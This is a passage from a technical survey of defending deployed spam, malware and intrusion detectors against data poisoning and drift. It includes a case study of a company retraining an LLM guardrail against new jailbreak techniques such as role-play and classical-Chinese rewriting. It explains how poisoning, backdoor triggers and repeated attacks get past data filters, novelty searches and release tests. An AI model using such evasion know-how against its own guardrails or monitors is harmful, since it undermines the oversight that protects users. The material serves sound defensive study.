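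Correcting a label in the stored data does not undo what a neural network has already learned from it. Further training on the corrected data may leave some of the old label's influence in place, while retraining from scratch removes it. Operators who normally continue training the old model therefore have a reason to retrain from scratch after revising many labels.

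## Tests of data filters and of checks before release

An operator can filter new examples before retraining and test the retrained model before it replaces the old one. Both work best against poison that affects many inputs. Filters may also remove the first samples of a new threat, because these can look just as suspicious as poison.

### Rejecting examples that do harm

*Reject On Negative Impact* (RONI) keeps an example out of training if the example makes the model worse. Nelson and colleagues proposed it alongside their attacks on SpamBayes. They tested each new message in five steps:

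1. Draw 20 messages at random from the mail already collected for training, and another 50 to test on.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and a second on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many of the 50 test messages each filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with four more random draws and average the difference.
5. Leave the new message out of training if it causes too many extra errors.

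One message would hardly change a filter trained on 10,000 others. In a training set of 20, its effect is large enough to measure.

About half of the 50 test messages were legitimate. Each message from the general attack, which fills spam with ordinary words, reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8. None of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cut-off between those values separates the two groups perfectly, though it is easier to find one after seeing both groups.

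A later test used inboxes of about 1,000 messages and set the cut-off in advance, from the effects of 50 ordinary messages. RONI again rejected every message from the general attack, but it also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. With no attack under way, using RONI lowered the share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly from 97% to 95%. It also raised the share of spam that the filter caught from 80% to 87%, probably because some of the rejected messages had been making the filter worse at detecting spam.

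RONI gave little protection against the attack on a single email. It removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when he had guessed them all. In the second case, the filter still misclassified 79% of the targets or marked them as unsure. The attack messages affect how the filter classifies one future email, and the messages RONI uses for testing may include nothing like it.

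RONI also tests each candidate alone. In the ridge example with L = 10, one poisoned file gives a new feature a weight of only 0.09, but a hundred together give it 0.91, so all hundred could pass if each is tested separately.

The procedure also made training about a hundred times slower in the larger test. An antivirus company that receives 450,000 new files a day would have to train more than two million extra models in that time, even if it reused the five models trained without the candidate. That may be feasible for a model based on word counts, but hardly for a large neural network. On a small scale, people can do something similar by hand. When a reader of the SpamBayes mailing list suggested adding RONI to the program, Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he thought he already did this intuitively when he trained his filter manually.

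Nelson and colleagues also tried keeping all the messages and recalculating the filter's two thresholds. The general attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so new thresholds might still separate them. They trained the filter on half of the mail and chose the thresholds from the scores of the other half. The filter stopped marking legitimate mail as spam, but once attack messages made up 1% of the mail, it marked almost all spam as unsure.

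### Voting by time slice

Anomaly detectors often train on unlabelled traffic that already contains attacks. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues remove attacks from such data with a method that assumes each attack lasts only a short time. They cut 300 hours of web traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each. The 100 models then voted on every packet in the next 100 hours of traffic. The researchers left out any packet that more than a share V of the models labelled abnormal, and trained the final detector on the rest.

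Suppose an attack appears in a share q of the slices. Models trained on those slices accept it as normal and the others reject it, so a share 1 − q of the votes are against it. The method removes the attack if 1 − q > V. With V = 0.45, an attack has to appear in at least 55 of the 100 slices to survive. A worm that spreads for 12 hours appears in about four or five.

The group tested two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl, on traffic to three university servers. The traffic included real attacks on forum software.

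| Detector and server | Attack packets found, unfiltered training | Attack packets found, filtered training | False positive rate, unfiltered | False positive rate, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 77% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
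| Payl, lists | 64% | 87% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Without filtering, Anagram learned the attacks as normal traffic and detected none of them. After filtering, it detected them all, but even its low false positive rates produced many false alarms. On www1, it raised about 775 false alarms and 99 real ones. Payl raised about 51,000 false alarms there and detected 76 attack packets, so filtering the data could not make up for an unsuitable detector.

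The table uses the values of V that gave the best detection, but an operator who doesn't know which attacks are in the data can't choose V this way. However, similar settings worked best on all three servers. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues study how to calibrate such detectors without a human expert.

An attacker can defeat the vote by repeating an attack. When Cretu and colleagues put the same attack packet into every slice and into the data to be filtered, the share of attack packets that Anagram found fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. The false positive rate stayed the same or fell slightly, so the operator would not have noticed the problem from the number of false alarms.

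The filter also removes genuine changes until they have enough votes. If a new version of a program starts sending a new kind of request, and V is 0.45, the requests must appear in 55 slices before the filter keeps them. That takes 165 hours, or almost a week. With V = 0.15, it takes more than ten days. With a higher V, the filter accepts requests from new software sooner, but it also accepts a repeated attack sooner.

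Cretu and colleagues propose that organisations share their models of abnormal traffic. Traffic that looks normal at one site because an attacker keeps sending it may still look abnormal elsewhere. The attacker would then have to run the same campaign at every participating site at the same time, which is harder, though less so for someone who controls thousands of hijacked computers.

### Outliers and the first samples of a new threat

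An outlier filter removes training examples that lie far from the others or that a model fits unusually badly. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three attacks that get past a broad range of these filters. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24%. Mislabelled near-copies of real programs have ordinary-looking features, so they are also hard to filter out, as Yang and colleagues found with six defences.

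A new malware family, by contrast, may look very unusual. Suppose an operator has 100,000 malicious files and discards the 1% least like the others. The first 20 files of a new ransomware family could easily be among those 1,000. If only those 20 files share a particular telltale feature, discarding them lowers the feature's ridge weight from 0.67 to zero (with L = 10). Once the family has grown to 5,000 files, the filter can remove at most a fifth of them and the detector learns to recognise the family, but the outbreak may be well under way by then.

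The operator could reduce the weight of suspicious examples instead of discarding them. If each of the 20 files counts as 0.3 of a file, the feature gets a weight of 0.38. But 20 poisoned files with the same suspicion score would have the same influence. Sending the files to an analyst is better both for learning from genuine files and for keeping out poisoned ones, as long as the analyst has time to review them.

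Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, compared demotion with removal in a different kind of detector, in which a language model classifies each network connection after looking up similar connections in a store of labelled records. An attacker poisons the store by adding records of attacks labelled as harmless.

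Their most useful defence checks whether a record's label fits its position by measuring the record's distance to the average position of every class. A record labelled harmless that lies 4 units from the harmless average and 1 unit from the nearest attack class gets a penalty of (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. The system subtracts 0.3 times this penalty, and two other penalties, from the record's search score, so the record is less likely to reach the language model.

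Demoting suspicious records worked better than removing them. The defended system did as well with 1% of the store poisoned as an undefended one with clean data, and reached 57% of that performance with 30% poisoned. However, the clean baseline was low, with an average F1 score of 0.27 across classes, compared with 0.68 for XGBoost on the same 499 connections.

The label check has the same weakness as an outlier filter when concepts drift. If a new attack looks like ordinary traffic, its first correctly labelled record lies near the harmless average, so the check penalises that record. The detector may then ignore the only record it could have used to learn the attack.

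### Limits per source and provenance records

An operator can also judge files by where they came from. Suppose a detector trains on 100,000 files and accepts at most 20 from any one account. An attacker who needs to supply 1% of the training set has to open 50 accounts, while one who needs five files can use a single account. Yang and colleagues succeeded with five files per target in more than half of their attempts, so the limit mainly helps against attacks that need a large share of the data.

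A strict limit would also discard most of the files from a large, honest supplier, such as another antivirus company. Operators therefore have to exempt some suppliers, and an attacker who gets files into an exempt supplier's collection avoids the limit.

*Provenance records* state where each file and its label came from. The records don't stop poison from entering the training set, but if an account turns out to belong to an attacker, the operator can delete everything it supplied and retrain. They also let the operator apply a version of RONI to a whole source, by training a model without one account's files and checking how it classifies them. If the model classifies most of the account's files labelled harmless as malicious, those labels should be checked. This could reveal a hundred mislabelled files that each have a tiny effect, but not a clean-label backdoor, whose files have correct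 labels.

Yang and colleagues recommend keeping provenance records and limiting the number or weight of very similar files. They also suggest checks, such as a sandbox run, for files whose antivirus labels changed suddenly or that barely count as malicious. They tested none of these measures. Kloft and Laskov's theoretical upper bound gives some support for limiting an attacker's share of the data.

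### How much an error-free test can rule out

Testing the retrained model on data from the same stream it trained on can hide poisoning. If the attacker's files have wrong labels in both the training and the test data, the test counts the poisoned model's wrong answers as correct. The operator therefore needs a trusted test set with independently checked labels, and should not use it for training, setting the threshold or choosing between models. The operator also needs to add new cases regularly, because a two-year-old set mostly covers threats from that time.

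Even a perfect result on such a set leaves room for errors. Suppose a model has a false positive rate of p and the test contains N independent harmless inputs. The probability that it flags none of them is

(1 − p)^N

Setting the probability of no false alarms in N cases, (1 − p)^N, to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A true false-alarm rate above about 3/N would produce at least one false alarm in N cases more than 95% of the time, so a test with none rules out such a rate with 95% confidence.

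If a detector raises no false alarms on 30,000 harmless samples, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false alarm rate is about 0.01%. A detector that screens a million harmless inputs a day could therefore still raise 100 false alarms a day. If a rare malware family has only 30 test files and the model detects all of them, the bound on its miss rate is about 10%, so it could still miss almost one file in ten. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 files with no misses, and most families don't have that many. Adding near-copies of the same files doesn't help, because they are not independent cases.

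In its first test, RONI rejected none of 120 ordinary messages, so its true rejection rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. In the larger test, which used a different cut-off, it rejected about 3% of ordinary messages.

Testing several models on the same set weakens the bound. A model with a true false positive rate of 0.01% has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000 samples without an alarm. If an operator tries 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The operator should use other data to choose between models and use the trusted set only for the final check.

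Testing each family and source separately also produces some failures by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of failing by luck, an operator who tests 200 families and investigates every failure should expect about ten investigations even if nothing is wrong. The operator can reduce these false alarms by collecting new samples from the families that failed and checking whether the result repeats.

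### Threats that the old model caught

A new model can be better on average and still miss malware that the old one caught. Suppose the old model finds 9,000 of 10,000 malicious files and the new one finds 9,200. The new model may have gained 200 detections and lost none, or gained 700 and lost 500. The second case is worse for users who lose protection against known threats, and attackers can reuse the 500 files that the new model misses but the old one caught.

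In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) counted these losses, which they call *negative flips*. They updated a small neural network every three months on two collections of Android apps, ELSA and TESSERACT. ELSA has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and TESSERACT covers 2014 to 2018. After each update, they compared the new model with the previous one on test apps from the current and all earlier periods.

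They also tried to prevent negative flips by adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty grows with the squared difference between the old and new models' outputs on each training example, with 1.5 times the weight on examples the old model classified correctly. The table gives averages over all updates. "Lost" is the share of all test malware that the old model caught and the new one missed.

| Continued training on | ELSA, lost | ELSA, found | TESSERACT, lost | TESSERACT, found |
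|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 3.17% | 84.0% | 2.92% | 84.9% |
| New data only, with penalty | 1.05% | 83.7% | 1.75% | 81.3% |
| All data so far | 1.16% | 87.1% | 0.54% | 92.3% |

On ELSA, the penalty prevented two-thirds of the losses with almost no reduction in detection. On TESSERACT, it prevented 40% of the losses, but the models found 3.6 percentage points less malware. Keeping all the old data gave the best detection on both collections and the fewest losses on TESSERACT. The penalty is therefore mainly useful to operators who can't train on all the old data. Other detectors lost more malware. For example, a linear classifier without the penalty lost up to 6.4% of the malware at each update.

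Harmless apps that an updated model newly flags may matter as much as the malware it stops detecting, which Ghiani and colleagues emphasise. When the network trained only on new ELSA data, it began to flag 0.48% of the harmless apps that the previous model had allowed. At that rate, a detector that screens a million harmless inputs would raise 4,800 new false alarms, though the update also corrects some old ones.

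Comparing old and new verdicts could also reveal targeted poisoning. The detectors that Yang and colleagues attacked had all classified the targets correctly beforehand, so every successful attack was a negative flip. But the operator would have to notice the target among the ordinary flips. If a test set has 24,000 malicious files and the updated detector misses 1% of them that the old one caught, the target is one of about 240. A short list of inputs whose verdicts must never change would make it stand out. The list could include well-known ransomware and the main programs of widely used software, such as WannaCry and the Kaspersky program in that experiment.

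The penalty could make existing poison harder to remove. It applies to all training examples, including those the old model got wrong. If the old model has a backdoor, keeping the new model close to it may preserve the backdoor.

### Why a narrow backdoor passes

Suppose a detector misses any malware that contains a certain string of bytes, and no ordinary file contains that string. A test on 30,000 ordinary malicious files, or even 30 million, then gives the same result as it would for a clean detector. The 3/N bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same source as the test set. After release, the attacker chooses the inputs and can put the string into every file he sends.

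Testing each family separately doesn't help either, because the backdoor is not tied to a family. Comparing old and new verdicts on stored files also won't reveal the backdoor unless one of those files happens to contain the string that triggers it.

To find the backdoor, a tester has to guess the trigger. One clue is an unusual value shared by a group of harmless files in the training data. The tester can add such values to known malware and see whether the verdict changes. This takes a lot of work if thousands of new values appear each month, most of them from ordinary software updates. It also fails against a selective trigger like Jigsaw's.

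### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

In *shadow running*, the new model scores live traffic while the old one still makes the decisions, and the operator looks at the inputs on which they disagree. The detector from the base-rate example screens a million inputs and catches 99 of 100 attacks, with 1,000 false alarms. Suppose a new model catches only 50 of those 99 attacks and no longer flags 300 of the 1,000 harmless inputs. The old model then blocks 349 inputs that the new one would allow, and 49 of them are attacks. A team that can review 500 inputs a day would find all 49 attacks in a day.

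Someone has to do this review because shadow running produces no user complaints. If the new model would have blocked a legitimate email, the recipient still gets it. The comparison also doesn't reveal attacks that both models miss, or a backdoor that the attacker doesn't use until the new model has replaced the old one.

In a *staged release*, the new model first goes to a small share of users. Suppose a detector runs on a million computers and the first stage covers a random 1% of them. If the new model wrongly blocks a program that one computer in 1,000 uses, about ten users are affected at first instead of 1,000. If only one computer in 100,000 uses the program, the chance that the first stage includes none of those computers is about 90%. A staged release also makes the other 99% of users wait longer for protection against new threats, which matters most during a fast outbreak.

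*Rollback* means returning to the previous model when something goes wrong. The operator has to store the old model together with its threshold, its feature-extraction software and any reference data, because a change in any of them can change the verdicts. The operator must also remove the examples that caused the problem from the training set, or the next retraining will bring the problem back. Until a corrected model is ready, users are again unprotected against threats the old model can't detect.

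These three measures are supported by general engineering practice and simple arithmetic like the examples above, rather than by experiments like those behind RONI and voting by time slice. They work well for sudden failures that users or analysts notice quickly. Slow poisoning is harder to reverse. If an attacker has added a little bad data every week for three months, last week's model is poisoned too, and the operator may have to go back three months to find a clean one.

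## Records and surveys from organisations that run detectors

Few operators publish how they retrain a detector while it is in service. The fullest account so far is *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updated a *guardrail* it sells between April and June 2026. This guardrail is a small language model that screens the prompts and replies of a larger one. Two of the eight authors work at Sangfor and the first author was an intern there, so the production figures are the company's account of its own product.

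### How Sangfor finds new threats

The guardrail has 1.7 billion parameters and labels each conversation harmful or harmless. Sangfor deployed the first version on 30 March 2026, after training it on about 200,000 records. Sangfor's blue team, the staff who defend the product, had written most of these records.

The blue team collects new jailbreak techniques from customers, its own attack exercises, research papers and security forums, then writes a description of each one and adds at least 30 examples. Customer complaints reveal most new harmful subjects. For example, a bank noticed that requests for help with gambling were getting through.

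The system also searches the traffic for subjects that nobody has reported. Another model turns each conversation into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The novelty score of a conversation x is its average distance from the ten most similar training examples:

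s(x) = (1/10) × (sum of the cosine distances from x to its 10 nearest training examples)

The system scores every training example against the others and sets the cut-off at the score that only 1% of them exceed. It groups conversations above the cut-off into clusters and sends a cluster to the blue team once it has 30 members. The team decides whether each cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise. After each update, the system recalculates the cut-off from the enlarged training set, so subjects the guardrail has learned no longer count as new.

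### What the rule of 30 means for rare and repeated inputs

Ming and colleagues did not test how this search treats rare or repeated inputs, but some consequences can be inferred from its rules.

Even without drift, about 1% of the traffic would exceed the cut-off, so the rule of 30 keeps the team's workload manageable but makes rare inputs easier to miss. A threat that appears twice a week takes 15 weeks to reach 30 members, even if the system keeps every example and puts them all in one cluster. An attack aimed at one victim may never reach 30, in which case a person has to find it some other way.

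Repeated inputs reach the blue team easily, because one sender could submit 30 variants of a message within a minute. Unless the system removes near-copies before counting, 300 junk messages in ten groups of very similar text would give the team ten clusters to review.

Near-copies in the training data have the opposite effect, because the score uses only ten neighbours. If the ten training examples nearest to a conversation all lie at a distance of 0.5, its score is 0.5. Adding four near-copies of the conversation to the training set lowers the score to about 0.3, and adding ten lowers it to almost zero. The guardrail might still block such a conversation, but the novelty search would no longer find it.

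The 30 examples in a confirmed cluster also have more influence than so few examples normally would, because the system uses them to generate about 4,000 training examples, more than 130 for each. Huang and colleagues showed in the laboratory that this kind of expansion can multiply poison. Ming and colleagues say they require human confirmation partly to make the process hard to poison. A reviewer can probably tell whether a cluster is about gambling, but could much more easily overlook an odd phrase that occurs in all 30 messages and could later serve as a trigger.

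### From 30 examples to a training set

A language model infers rewriting rules from examples of a new jailbreak technique. The system applies these rules to plain requests from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones, and each request keeps its label. One technique, for example, rewrites requests in classical Chinese, so the guardrail trains on both harmful and harmless requests in that style and cannot classify them by style alone.

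The system writes both harmful and harmless requests about each new subject. It might pair a request for a betting strategy with one for advice on discouraging gambling. Without such pairs, the guardrail could learn to block every mention of gambling.

Automated checks then return malformed or mislabelled examples for repair. The deployed guardrail classifies each remaining example eight times. An example counts as hard if any of the eight verdicts is wrong or if the average confidence is 0.8 or less. The system keeps all the hard examples. It also keeps half as many easy examples as hard ones for the label that the guardrail already handles better, and a quarter as many for the other label.

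The published totals imply that the gambling round had 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. Adding 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones gives a training set of 2,740 examples, 69% of them harmful. The table compares this mixture with others in two rounds. "Role-play" is a jailbreak technique that presents a harmful request as part of a story or game.

| Training set | Gambling: harmful missed | Gambling: harmless flagged | Role-play: harmful missed | Role-play: harmless flagged |
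|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, not retrained | 57.4% | 17.8% | 2.6% | 66.9% |
| All 4,000 new examples | 3.1% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Hard examples only | 10.1% | 8.8% | 10.6% | 3.1% |
| Sangfor's mixture | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Sangfor's two rates swapped | 3.4% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 1.4% |

The first version allowed most requests for help with gambling and blocked most harmless role-play. Training only on its mistakes and doubtful cases worked worse than training on the full set. Sangfor's mixture did about as well as the full set with roughly a third to nearly half fewer new examples. Leaving out these examples also makes the training sets in later rounds smaller, because each round trains a new model from the same starting point on the examples kept from all rounds.

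### Release and results

The system releases a retrained model if its F1 score is at least 0.95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 0.05 on any earlier one. If the score on the new threat is below 0.90, the system generates more data. In all other cases, it trains the model further with reinforcement learning that penalises missed threats more than false alarms. After two failed attempts, people take over.

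| New threat, in order of update | F1, first version | F1, after its own update | F1, after all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| False claims about territory | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Role-play | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Requests disguised as mathematical symbols | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

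The release rule compares each model only with the previous one, so it would allow slow forgetting. A drop of 0.04 in each of five updates would pass every time and add up to 0.20. Here, no threat's score fell by as much as 0.01 after its own update. On six public tests of general screening, the final model scored between 0.002 lower and 0.030 higher than the first.

Ming and colleagues drew the test sets mostly from live traffic, after removing the 30 starting examples. They also reproduced three published jailbreak attacks, on which the final model scored 0.92 to 0.97. This is fairly good evidence that the guardrail learned the techniques and not just Sangfor's examples. The tests do not measure how many harmful prompts the guardrail misses across all its traffic.

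An update usually took 16 hours: about two for the blue team to confirm the threat and prepare the evidence, five to generate data, three to check and rebalance it, and six to train. Two of the six rounds needed the further training stage and took 24 hours. The manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours. Ming and colleagues say the system needs roughly a fifth of the time, but that figure compares its fastest updates with the slowest manual ones. The system's times are also measured from when the blue team begins work, so they exclude the time a threat goes unnoticed.

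Fifteen new threats needed an update in two months, and the system dealt with 14. It failed on an attack in a language with little available text, in which the models that generate the training data are weak. With only 15 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 68% to nearly 100%. The count also covers only threats that somebody noticed.

Anthropic has described a similar procedure for Claude. When it activated stricter protections in May 2025, it said it could respond to a newly found jailbreak by generating similar synthetic ones and training a new classifier on them. Unlike Sangfor's paper, the announcement does not give results for successive versions.

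### Malware on real computers

Sangfor's guardrail learns from examples of the traffic it screens. Many detectors that judge a program by its behaviour learn from sandbox data but have to work on *endpoints*, the computers that people use. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this difference in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*.

Kaya and colleagues had about a million records of program runs that an antivirus company collected on customers' Windows computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The records cover 900 malicious programs and 25,000 harmless ones. The company's earlier checks, such as lists of known files, had not settled whether these programs were harmful. For comparison, the researchers gathered sandbox records of about 150,000 programs from the same period. They trained on programs first seen before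 April 2018 and tested on later ones.

| Training records | Test records | Malware found at a false positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Endpoint | about 17% |
| Sandbox, with improved training | Endpoint | about 22% |
| Endpoint | Endpoint | about 49% |
| Endpoint, with improved training | Endpoint | about 52% |

Much of the gap arises because blocklists and signatures remove most familiar malware, including exact copies of known files, before it reaches the detector, leaving the harder cases. When Kaya and colleagues changed the mix of programs in the sandbox test to reflect this, the detection rate fell from 95% to about 60%.

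Malware from no known family made up 24% of the malicious programs in the endpoint test but only 5% in the sandbox test. A sandbox-trained model that found 93% of all sandbox malware found only 38% of this group. A test dominated by well-known families can therefore make a detector look far better than it will be when it runs after other checks.

Some malware stops running when it detects a sandbox, so it leaves a very short record there. A model trained on such records learns to treat a short record as a sign of malware. This doesn't help on a real computer, where the same program keeps running and leaves a longer record.

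A drift monitor did not solve the problem. Kaya and colleagues set one to reject 15% of the sandbox test records. On endpoint records, it rejected 68% of the malicious ones and 46% of the harmless ones, and the detector found 26% of the malware that remained. Out of 1,000 malicious programs, the monitor would reject 677 and the detector would catch 83 of the other 323, so the monitor helps only if somebody can review the rejected programs. The mismatch between sandbox and endpoint records exists from the first day of deployment, so retraining more often on sandbox records would probably not remove it.

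Repeated records of the same program can contain new information, unlike copies of a file, because the program can behave differently on different computers. Training on four records of each program instead of one raised detection from 43% to 49.5%, but using 16 raised it only to 49.9%.

The antivirus product's earlier checks had already dealt with the easier programs, so the low figures do not describe the whole product. They may even be slightly too high, because Kaya and colleagues used the test data to choose the best 20 versions of each model. The test contained only about 400 malicious programs, all from 2018 and from one company's customers. The gap between 95% and 17% is too large for these limits to explain, but another company's detector could have a quite different endpoint detection rate.

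### Deliberate attempts to mistrain a detector

The clearest public account of attackers trying to poison a deployed detector comes from Google. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) says advanced groups of spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but does not say whether any of them worked.

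These attackers supplied false labels, whereas the 2008 attacks on SpamBayes relied on correct labels and misleading words. User reports are valuable to an operator because they arrive quickly and cost nothing, but anyone with an account can submit them.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group of users or internet addresses contributes to the training data. One option is to give each additional report from the same user less weight. If a user's first report counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third and so on, then 1,000 reports from one account count as about 7.5. An attacker can get around this by buying 1,000 accounts and sending one report from each, since those reports still count as 1,000. He also recommends shadow running and a trusted test set.

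Kaspersky researchers, writing on Securelist, consider poisoning far more dangerous to the company's anti-spam model than inputs designed to fool the finished model. They explain that outsiders cannot interact with the model directly because it is only one part of a larger system. They cite the Gmail case as an example, so their assessment does not add a separate incident.

The VirusTotal case is harder to interpret. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, includes it in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to an early text of the case, *VirusTotal Poisoning*, researchers noticed an unusual rise in samples of one ransomware family, many of which had arrived within a short time. The samples had identical text strings and compile times, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. Someone had turned one original file into many variants using metame, a program that rewrites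 code while trying to preserve what it does.

Another version of the text, *added VirusTotal case-study*, credits the report to Christiaan Beek and McAfee's threat research team. It says that several antivirus vendors began to classify the files as part of the ransomware family, although most of the files would not run. The entry in AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, makes the weaker claim that the variants would not always run.

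NIST's taxonomy describes the result as misclassification of the family. The case text supports only the narrower claim that broken files received the family's label and entered data that vendors could use for training. It gives no error rate for any detector before or after the submissions. The motive is also uncertain, and a copy of the ATLAS entry in PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* appears to list the actor as unknown. Someone testing metame, or checking which variants antivirus engines would recognise, might have submitted the same files.

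Identical strings and compile times made these near-copies recognisable, but a more careful attacker could change both. Laboratory work by Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, among others, shows that poisoning through antivirus labels is practical, but it does not establish what the person behind these submissions intended.

### Faults without an attacker

Detectors in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, have suddenly blocked legitimate mail several times. From 25 April 2025, one of its machine-learning models sent messages from Gmail accounts to the junk folder. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam* quotes Microsoft's explanation that these messages resembled ones used in spam attacks. On 1 May, Microsoft reported that returning to the previous model had solved the problem. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) gives the same starting date and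 remedy.

A user on Microsoft's forum reported in *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish* that the same email had reached one recipient but been quarantined for another. A reply linked this to the incident. Such differences make a fault harder to diagnose, because a test message may arrive normally.

The new version probably caused the problem, since the earlier model did not. Microsoft did not say in its explanation what had changed in the new version. Training on a large spam campaign that used Gmail accounts could have made ordinary Gmail messages look suspicious, but so could a lower threshold or a programming error. The published accounts contain no evidence of poisoning.

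Days earlier, from 22 to 24 April, a Microsoft model had flagged legitimate emails with links to Adobe as spam, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. Microsoft again blamed the emails' similarity to spam, as quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes machine learning bug flagging Adobe emails as spam*. In December 2024, a recent change to the model that screens outgoing mail had a similar effect, according to a Microsoft notice relayed in AppRiver's *Users' outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam* (2024).

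A model can also disrupt email without labelling anything as spam. On 4 September 2026, an anti-spam model wrongly slowed part of the traffic between Exchange Online and other mail systems. Suped's *Microsoft resolves Exchange Online external email delays* (2026) reports that Microsoft disabled the model and added the affected senders' addresses to an allow list. The status service IsDown's *Users may experience delays receiving email messages from external domains* gives the same cause and reports that Microsoft disabled the throttling rules the model had triggered.

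#### A faulty rule

In February 2026, Exchange Online quarantined legitimate emails as phishing. Microsoft's service notice *EX1227432* (2026) dates the incident from 5 to 12 February and attributes it to an updated rule for web addresses that was meant to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing. To users this looked much like the Gmail incident, but no retrained model was involved.

Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026) reports that Microsoft referred to constantly changing criteria for suspicious messages when explaining the error. *Microsoft anti phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails Teams messages*, a summary of the preliminary incident report, says that a logic error caused an anti-phishing rule to flag thousands of legitimate addresses, and that the rule also blocked messages in Teams, Microsoft's chat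 program.

Attackers had altered their methods and the operator had to respond, as happens with retraining. A study that counted every sudden rise in false positives as a failure of machine learning would misclassify this case. Cleaning the training data would not have prevented the rise, but testing the new rule on a large sample of legitimate addresses might have.

#### Duplicate rows at Cloudflare

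Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, uses a trained model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or an automated program. The model needs a file that lists its features, and a database query regenerates this file every five minutes. Cloudflare (2025) reports that repeated rows in the file brought down much of the network on 18 November 2025.

At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query that produced the model's feature list did not specify which of two internal databases to read, so under the new permissions it returned entries from both, and the list more than doubled in length. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had room for 200. When the list exceeded that limit, the newer version of the software crashed and visitors saw error pages.

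The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have blocked many real visitors. Nobody had retrained the model and the traffic had not changed, so comparing incoming requests with past ones would not have revealed the cause.

The team initially suspected a flood of hostile traffic, because the network recovered and failed again every few minutes and Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down at the same time. The failures were intermittent because engineers were updating the database gradually, so at first some versions of the file were good and others bad. Engineers replaced the file with an earlier version, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. All systems were normal by 17:06.

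Cloudflare distributes the file quickly to keep up with bots' changing tactics, so the bad version also spread quickly. A staged release would have limited the damage but delayed responses to new bots. The company said afterwards it would check its own configuration files as strictly as data from users and add more ways to switch features off across the whole network.

| Incident | Immediate cause | Did attackers cause it? | Known effect on a trained model |
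|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Mass reports of spam as "not spam" | Yes | None published |
| VirusTotal | Many altered copies of one ransomware file | Someone submitted them on purpose, but the motive is unknown | Mislabelled data, no measured change in errors |
| Exchange Online, April 2025 | New version of a spam model | No sign of it | False positives until Microsoft restored the old model |
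| Exchange Online, February 2026 | Logic error in a rule for web addresses | No sign of it | None, since a rule was at fault |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Duplicate rows in a feature file | No | Crashes, or a score of zero for all requests |

### What practitioners fear and what agencies advise

Surveys could find attacks that companies never publish, but the best-known ones are several years old. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. At 25 of them, staff said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. They named poisoning more often than any other attack as the one that would harm them most. This ranking reflects concern rather than recorded attacks, and an organisation without the right tools would also struggle to tell whether it had been attacked.

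For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners which attacks they had encountered and which worried them. No characteristic of an organisation predicted whether it had faced threats, but organisations that had faced them, or expected to become targets, had more defences. The survey was not limited to people who run malware or spam detectors, so its results do not show how often those systems are poisoned.

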